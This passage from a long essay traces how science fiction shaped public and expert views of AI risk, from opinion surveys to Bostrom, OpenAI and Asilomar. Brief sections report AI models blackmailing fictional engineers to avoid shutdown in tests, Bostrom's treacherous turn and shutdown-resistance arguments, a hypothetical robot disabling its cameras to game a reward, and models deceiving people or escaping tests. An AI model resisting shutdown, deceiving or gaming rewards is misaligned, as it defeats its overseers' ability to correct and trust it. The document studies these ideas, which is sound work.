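When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. The researchers concluded that Americans are afraid of the weapons themselves. That seems the most likely explanation, although people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, the position of stockings on a display affected which pair shoppers chose, but none of the shoppers mentioned it.

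Scharre's impression may still be accurate, because he was writing about the debate over the weapons, where people can keep mentioning the same film even if it hasn't changed the public's mind. Officials may also overestimate the public's reaction. According to *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement*, a joint project by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence concluded that policymakers either absorb popular stories about AI or respond to them because they expect the public to believe them.

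Other experiments suggest that opinion about these weapons can change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when a question presented the weapons as more necessary. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that the best guide to public opinion is what people say without prompting, and that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. If she had described weapons that turned on their masters, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. Horowitz replied on Duck of Minerva (2016) that measuring how political framing moves opinion is a different task from measuring opinion without context.

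Neither of them tested a scenario in which weapons turn on their operators, which is a very short science fiction story. Horowitz's results suggest that such a story might well lower support for autonomous weapons, at least while respondents are taking the survey. But the results may not hold in other countries or for other uses of the weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which describes an experiment in several countries, points out that earlier experiments used almost only American respondents and often described attacks on terrorists, which may have raised approval.

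### A friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a whole film, whereas the reminder in Young and Carpenter's survey took a few minutes. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. Both films came out in 2012 and had the same audience rating, and the students found them equally absorbing.

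Students who watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer might do. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and it was still 0.97 about two weeks later. This large and lasting effect is partly unsurprising, because one questionnaire statement was "I could name several chores" that robots might do for old people, and these students had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot did such chores.

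Their willingness to use such a robot hardly changed. It was 0.16 points higher than in the other group, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, and 0.12 points higher after two weeks. Appel and colleagues nevertheless reported an indirect effect of 0.30. They got it by multiplying the links in a chain:

- The film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
- Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a feeling that robots fitted the student's own life and principles.
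- Each extra point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

The product of these is 0.30, but only the first link is experimental. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel that robots fitted their principles, and a student who already liked robots might have scored high on all three. The paper's conclusion that science fiction leads to "greater acceptance" of a technology is therefore stronger than its evidence. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of robots may also have put some students off, which would explain why the overall change was so small. They add that a film about dangerous human pride might have had a more negative effect.

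Their paper also describes an experiment by Rapp and colleagues (2014) that is relevant to science fiction. People used information from a story to answer questions about the real world even when the setting was fantastical, but less often than when it was ordinary.

### Science fiction, news and conversation

Larger surveys have better samples but don't control what people watch. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This let them test whether people who watched a lot of science fiction in March had changed their minds about AI by October.

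On average, viewing had no detectable association with support for AI. Each step up on a four-step viewing scale, from rarely to nearly every day, went with a rise of 0.02 points in support on a scale from 0 to 4. Following technology news had five times that effect, and news coverage at the time was more often hopeful than alarming.

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The table gives the support that the researchers' model predicts for the autumn.

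| Other habit | Rarely watch science fiction | Watch it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talk about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, while those who talked about technology a lot became less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that hopeful news makes the friendly machines in films seem more realistic, and that people prefer to talk about the frightening ones. These are plausible guesses, but the survey did not record what anyone read or said. All three combinations of habits the researchers tested added less than one percentage point to the share of variation their model explained.

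Later researchers have cited this survey as evidence that watching science fiction is associated with support for AI, although it found no such link overall. They cite it alongside a survey by Nader and colleagues (2022), *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Through Entertainment Media*, for the claim that viewing predicts attitudes to AI. These citations make the evidence look more settled than it is.

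Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. The *Terminator* films were the most common example, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named them or Skynet, and 56 mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Far more people said "robots" or "computer". Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else.

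In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers gave people a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger out of control, together with pictures of helpful robots or of villains such as Skynet and Ultron. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the alarming text with the villains, and highest among those who got the hopeful text with the helpful robots. This is close to the test needed for the Singularity Institute's disclaimer about storytelling, which would present the same argument with and without robot imagery. But the researchers measured support for AI and did not ask whether the villains made the warning look silly, as the institute feared they would.

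### Fear and interest

A frightening story can also make a technology attractive. The usual example is the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), which helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. In a February 2024 survey, published in 2025, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying human minds into computers) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which is possible yet. Each step up in science fiction viewing, on the same four-step scale, was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a scale from 0 to 4, so the most frequent viewers scored almost a full point higher than the least frequent. For terraforming, the increase was 0.16 points per step.

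Television has not portrayed mind uploading especially favorably. One episode of *Black Mirror* shows people repeatedly electrocuting a copied mind, though another shows two dead lovers reunited in a pleasant simulation. Heavy viewers may have concluded that the technology was exciting as well as dangerous. But participants answered the survey only once, so it is just as possible that people who already liked such ideas watched more science fiction.

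These results are compatible with Young and Carpenter's. Most people have nothing to gain from a weapon that chooses its own victims, so a story can do little to make one attractive. Mind uploading offers the hope of living for ever, which may still appeal to people when the plot is grim. Answers to a question about support also combine feelings that can have opposite effects. If a film makes one viewer more frightened and another more curious, average support may not change, and a researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the film had no effect.

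Fiction may change what people consider justified as well as what they support. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which people exposed to dystopian stories were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce their trust in politics, although most people would have predicted that they would.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish between what people can imagine and what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, and asked them to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. The bad futures were vivid and came easily. About a third of the students just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly brief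 and vague, such as better healthcare.

When Vicsek and Pinter asked separately what was likely to happen, the students tended to expect milder versions of the problems in the films, which they did not usually take as forecasts. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images had reached people who did not seek them out. Interviews cannot prove that films caused the difference, since people may find disasters easier to describe than happiness whatever they watch. But the finding fits Yudkowsky's complaint about *The Matrix*, that most of the work in forecasting is deciding which futures to consider. A story could narrow the futures people consider without changing their answers to a question about support, and most opinion surveys would miss that effect.

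### Mass audiences and committed readers

These studies mostly tested films and television on the general public or on students. The early AI risk debate involved small groups who had read novels for years, knew one another's favourites and argued about the plots. A film that has no effect on the average American might still have changed the life of one person in a thousand. A survey of 1,000 people would not detect that, but a movement as small as the one around the Singularity Institute needed only a few such people.

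The survey respondents most like the members of these online communities are Young and Carpenter's heavy viewers and the science fiction fans in Brewer and colleagues' survey who talked about technology nearly every day. Both groups were more hostile than other people to the machines they were asked about. The Extropians were also immersed in science fiction and talked about little except technology, but most of them wanted more of it as fast as possible, so immersion in the genre and constant discussion don't necessarily produce fear.

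They also followed technology closely, which was associated with the opposite result in Brewer and colleagues' survey. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effects almost cancel out for somebody who watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology nearly every day. That person would be about a tenth of a point more favourable to AI than somebody who rarely did any of these things. Few respondents can have had all three habits to that degree, so the calculation is a weak basis for predicting how such people think, and it gives no support to the claim that science fiction frightened them.

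Another limitation of the surveys is that support for a ban does not reveal which threat a respondent has in mind. Someone who opposes AI may be thinking of extinction, unemployment or surveillance. In the open answers of 2020, people mentioned unemployment and surveillance about equally often, and a takeover somewhat more often. To find out whether Vinge's novels made his readers expect a single runaway machine, researchers would have had to give one of them to some interested readers and a different novel, perhaps *Accelerando*, to others, then ask months later how they thought AI would go wrong, which none of these studies did.

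### Stories in training data

Since 2025 researchers have also tested whether text about hostile AI affects AI systems themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that a language model trained on many predictions of misbehaving AI might come to behave that way, and suggested filtering out such text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) revisited tests in which earlier models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid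 being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil, including science fiction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports that its models stopped after training that included stories about admirable AIs, but this does not establish what caused the blackmail. The controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* is better evidence, although its extra documents were synthetic and not novels. This kind of influence differs from the one critics of the early debate had in mind, because it can change how a program behaves even if no human reader believes the story.

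## From forums to books, newspapers and institutions, 2014 to 2017

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute had few impressive endorsements. Less than five years later, prominent AI researchers and company founders signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which covered self-improving machines and existential risk. The arguments had changed little, but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had restated them, famous people had repeated them, and AI had begun to work much better.

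### Bostrom's version of the argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. Bostrom had argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in the 1990s and now directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The book opens with a fable, a form that writers on LessWrong also liked. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them. One bird suggests learning to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Bostrom dedicated the book to the doubting sparrow.

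Much of the book's case for alarm depends on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could therefore be highly intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

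According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals would still want many of the same things along the way. Bostrom discussed five:

- survival, because a machine that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal
- an unchanged goal, because a later version with a different goal would pursue that instead
- more intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

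He noted exceptions here too. An agent might change its own goals to win a trading partner's trust, or skip learning something that an expert could tell it.

Bostrom argued that if one machine gained a decisive lead over everyone else and had a goal that left people out, it would have reason to take matter and energy that people need, and to stop them from switching it off. Testing would not reveal the danger, he argued, because the machine might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it was weak and turning on people once it was strong. Yudkowsky had warned Ben Goertzel about this in 2003.

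The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless goal. To argue that such a machine was likely, Bostrom also had to claim that simple goals are easier to program than humane ones, so a programmer in a hurry would choose a simple one. This was reasonable when people expected to write an AI's goal by hand. It is much less convincing now that companies train models on human writing instead of programming in a final goal, though training can still produce aims that nobody intended.

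### What Bostrom took from the lists

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel titled one section "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He thought Yudkowsky had already published all of the book's big ideas in some form, but admitted that this was slightly unfair to Bostrom, who had worked out many of the details.

The archives show that it was unfair about the orthogonality thesis. In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a system could be highly intelligent and still have no motive to act morally. Yudkowsky took several more years to reach that position, and their messages don't prove that Bostrom's reply persuaded him.

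The book's convergence thesis builds on work by Steve Omohundro, who presented an early version at a 2007 Singularity Institute conference. The chapter on takeoff speed uses vocabulary from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, such as "overhang" for resources already available for an AI to exploit.

Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is clearest where Bostrom names him. One passage describes an AI that gets tiny machines built by ordering DNA through the post, almost the same plot as in *That Alien Message*. Another borrows Yudkowsky's joke about old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to humans. Bostrom uses these science fiction covers as an example when he warns readers not to expect human motives in a machine.

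In both places Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic volume that Bostrom had co-edited. A reader who checked the notes would find an Oxford University Press book rather than a forum post. Universities and forums also overlapped in other ways. The e-book of the takeoff debate describes Hanson as a research associate of Bostrom's institute, a connection that Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew about when they were arguing on a blog.

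In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky, Hanson, Carl Shulman and Roko Mijic, who had posted the basilisk. He also thanked Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Several of them later became the best-known people to take the danger from AI seriously. They had discussed it with Bostrom before the book came out, so their support is weak evidence that the book persuaded them.

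### What he left out

Early in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would avoid the word "singularity" because it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". He also declined to give a timetable, and wrote that the book did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. This was very different from Yudkowsky's confident predictions on the Extropians list.

The tone also changed. Bostrom told readers that many of the book's points "are probably wrong" and asked them not to mistake each new idea for the nearest familiar cliché. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club. He thought Bostrom made the same subject, which would normally "reek of SF", presentable to serious adults.

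Bostrom kept some of the older material. He still calculated that a civilisation from Earth could only ever reach about six billion galaxies, even at the speed of light. The size of that possible future makes extinction look far worse than the loss of everyone now alive. An endnote traces the idea of enclosing a star to collect its energy back through the physicist Freeman Dyson to the novelist Olaf Stapledon.

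Journalists immediately picked up the contrast with fiction. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opened by saying that the end might come from a machine trying to make more paper clips rather than from "an evil robot overlord". Chen credited the example to Bostrom, which simplified its history but made it more respectable.

Goertzel's main objection, as in 2010, was that a possible disaster is not necessarily a likely one. He also thought Bostrom had treated a danger specific to one design, a machine that maximises a reward, as a danger of AI in general.

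### Summits and funders

From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences where its staff spoke alongside well-known scientists and inventors. The investor Peter Thiel backed the summits. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit and used the visit to approach Thiel, who was already interested in their subject and became an early investor in DeepMind.

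Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said that Yudkowsky's online essays got him interested in the subject. He gave money to the Singularity Institute, then helped found a centre for existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of the early field. Tallinn began giving money after the arguments had persuaded him, so it makes little sense to treat arguments and funding as rival explanations.

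At about the same time, the institute cleaned up its image by selling the "Singularity" name to Singularity University and renaming itself MIRI. Timelines Wiki dates AI safety's separation from transhumanism to the period beginning in 2013.

Gizmodo reports that Thiel, despite his earlier donation, criticized Yudkowsky in a recent series of private lectures on the Antichrist. Thiel described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

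### Famous names and a popular explainer

In the spring of 2014, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a short article warning that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake people ever made. They tied it to the new film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer, and this helped the article get into the news.

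Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared building it to summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned too. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* noted that all three had joined Tegmark in the headlines.

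Goertzel suspected that Bostrom's book had helped to alarm Gates, Musk and Hawking. The book cannot have prompted Hawking's first article on AI, which came out some months earlier, though two of his co-authors had been talking to Bostrom. None of the three men worked on AI. Their fame got the subject into newspapers but added nothing to the argument, and critics could reasonably ask why a cosmologist would know about the risks of AI.

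Tim Urban probably did more than any of them to explain the reasoning. In January 2015 he published a long two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why, which he illustrated with stick figures and which drew heavily on Bostrom and Kurzweil. Urban complained that people associate AI with films, then told a story about Turry, a robot arm built by a small company to write notes in convincing handwriting. Turry asks for internet access to collect more samples, and the engineers allow it an hour. A month later everybody on Earth dies, and Turry then fills space with machines that write notes.

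The story in Urban's essay combines a badly chosen goal, a fast takeoff and a treacherous turn, all of which forum members had discussed for a decade. Musk recommended the essay to his followers. Urban's readers first encountered these ideas through a story, much as readers of *That Alien Message* had.

### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its first big conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people from the older AI risk groups attended. In an open letter that followed, thousands of signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which went to university researchers through a grant competition.

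According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the median estimate for human-level AI among researchers at the conference was 2045, though some expected it to take hundreds of years. Tegmark wrote on the website Edge that most AI researchers at the conference put the chance of human-level AI arriving in their lifetime above 50 per cent. Researchers who accept an invitation to such a meeting are not typical of their field, and the wider survey of 2016 produced a later date.

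Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he e-mailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December with pledges of $1 billion.

This is the reasoning of Daniel Cliff, the billionaire in Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights*. It is also in tension with Bostrom's warning, in the book Altman recommended, that projects in a close race may cut back on safeguards. Fear of AI thus helped create one of the companies that have done the most to speed up its development. People worried about the danger then helped fund the company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, sixty times what it had given Yudkowsky's institute the year before.

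The Asilomar meeting of January 2017 produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted. One calls for strict controls on AI systems that can improve or copy themselves. Another advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, since experts disagree. Others cover privacy, sharing the benefits of AI and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

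A panel of AI researchers that met at Asilomar in 2009 was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about losing control of AI. The contrast with the 2017 conference there shows how much more respectable the subject had become, though the two meetings had different guests. The 23 principles from 2017 committed signatories to little, and even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign them all.

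### Terminator pictures and thirty years of news

Tegmark complained on Edge that within a day of the Puerto Rico letter's release, reporters had called it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. He wrote that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed and accused BBC News of publishing a false headline.

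Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute also recalls, in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that in the early days every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". Her claim rests on memory, but Yudkowsky and others have made the same complaint. The institute has since tried to offer alternatives to the film. It runs a contest in which teams imagine good futures with AI, and has helped to fund a prize for hopeful television scripts.

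*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) draws on a much larger body of evidence, more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers then read each paragraph, rated its mood and marked which hopes and fears it expressed.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from a very low level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in the whole period, fewer than eight a year.

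Even that figure may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if any one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it counted was a mistake. At that rate, some forty of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the errors but missed about two-fifths of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz also used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples when defining loss of control, so a worker might have marked a passing reference to a film as a fear.

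Among the subjects that the newspaper attached to its AI articles, science fiction was most prominent in the early 1990s, well before the fear of losing control rose. "Doomsday" was among the distinctive subjects in 2010–2015. However, the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction grew over time. Because the two measures show different trends, the results do not support a simple account in which films made newspaper coverage of AI more fearful.

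Fast and Horvitz checked one trend outside the newspaper. They trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear grew there too, which makes it less likely that the rise was a quirk of one newsroom. This does not show whether reporters influenced readers or both were reacting to the same events.

### How researchers moved away from fiction

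In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which focused on accidents rather than superintelligence. By accidents they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They observed that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, citing Bostrom's book as the example. They thought such scenarios unnecessary and likely to lead to speculation "that lack[s] precision".

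Their illustration was an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- If it earned a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras.
- It should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but cannot ask people about every object.
- It might learn to mop by experiment, and put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
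- Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

The vase example is close to the older argument, because a designer who rewards the robot only for cleaning has in effect told it that nothing else matters. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would also try to stop people from changing things. They also considered comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but that fails when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the robot is holding a heavy box.

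"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an office robot that knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention the vase. The paperclip maximiser makes the same point with a planet, and Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, appears in Bostrom's acknowledgements. The paper changed the scale and tone more than the idea. The office robot is also invented, but any laboratory can build a simulated room with a vase in it and measure how often the vase breaks, which nobody could do with the paperclip maximiser.

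This choice also favoured one threat model over others. Badly specified goals became a list of experiments that a student could start on. The list excluded arms races and deliberate misuse because they are not accidents in this sense.

Four years later, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons. The problem involves too many people for any one researcher to solve. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Researchers preferred to explain their work through smaller problems, as Amodei and colleagues had. Finally, the idea had first become popular as "a science-fiction trope", and sensational press reports had put some academics off.

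Critch and Krueger offered the last reason in a preface, without survey evidence. It is believable because it fits the answers Alexander Kruel got from the experts he questioned. But the other three reasons would apply even if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Arguments, money, fame and working AI

Forum members had worked out the main arguments by about 2003, but few AI researchers paid attention for the next ten years. The quality of the arguments therefore cannot explain why attention came in 2014. Money alone cannot explain it either, because Thiel had been donating for years by then. His donations kept the Singularity Institute going long enough to benefit when opinion changed.

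Bill Joy was already prominent in 2000, but his essay did not start a field of research on AI safety. The greatest difference in 2014 was that AI was visibly improving. Neural networks had begun to recognise pictures and speech far better than earlier programs, and Google had just bought DeepMind. Joy's warning also lost attention to the technology crash and the attacks of September 2001, so his case suggests, but does not prove, that fame alone was not enough.

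According to Goertzel, people used to call him crazy when he told them he was building a general AI. By 2015 they were as likely to ask whether Google had already built one, and then whether it would kill everyone. This fits the trend in the *New York Times*, where coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, nearly five years before Bostrom's book, although Fast and Horvitz were not sure why.

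Advances in AI explain why people started to worry, but they don't explain why people worried about a machine that conceals its aims until it is strong. The same advances also led researchers to study biased software and lost jobs, and nothing about a picture-recognition program suggests such a machine. People on mailing lists had already spent years on that idea. Bostrom then made it respectable, and Musk and Hawking brought it to a wide audience. The worry spread within about eighteen months, which is too short a time to measure each influence separately.

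### Threat models in 2017 and 2026

The older and newer concerns have not merged. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that use "safety" differently. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights applied it to harms such as discrimination, while SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied it to mass casualties and enormous financial damage. At a 2023 summit on AI safety, Vice President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

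Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division between the two fields. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by the terms they used. About 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms and the rest used both. By their measure, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Sorting by keyword makes the camps look more separate and uniform than they are. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields, and a paper on safety may not be about losing control of AI.

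Critics still bring up the fear's origins in fiction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and hardly any discussion of infrastructure or corporate power. They worry that such ideas now guide policy, noting that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. Their sample covered only original articles in two databases, up to September 2024, so it missed much of the technical work, which researchers often publish online or at conferences, and more recent evidence from models that have deceived people or escaped from tests.

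Vinge raised arms races in 1998 as a way for everyone to die, but Wang describes how people now use fear of a Chinese victory to argue for American policies, including limits on chip exports. Gradual loss of control was the oldest of these ideas and the slowest to attract researchers. Critch and Krueger included economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" in their list of dangers, and since 2025 Krueger and others have studied the problem under the name "gradual disempowerment".

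The standings in the table are judgements and not measurements.

| Threat model | Early advocates | Standing in 2017 | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runaway agent | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | The best-known version, which most AI researchers thought unlikely | More plausible now that AI speeds up AI research, but no company has left the others far behind |
| Misspecified goal | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell | The most respectable version, with its own technical research | A familiar fault in real systems, with more concern about what training instils than about wording |
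| Arms race | Vinge, and Egan in fiction | A subject of the Asilomar principles, with little research | Central to policy, as a reason both for restraint and for haste |
| Misuse | Joy, Goertzel | A minor theme on the forums, and better known from the campaign against autonomous weapons | A main concern of governments and AI companies |
| Gradual loss of control | Butler, Moravec, Stross | Mostly a subject for essays and novels | A small field of research |
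| Present-day harms | Researchers on bias and privacy, and sceptics such as Cegłowski | A growing field, largely separate from AI safety | About as many conference papers as safety, with limited collaboration between the two |
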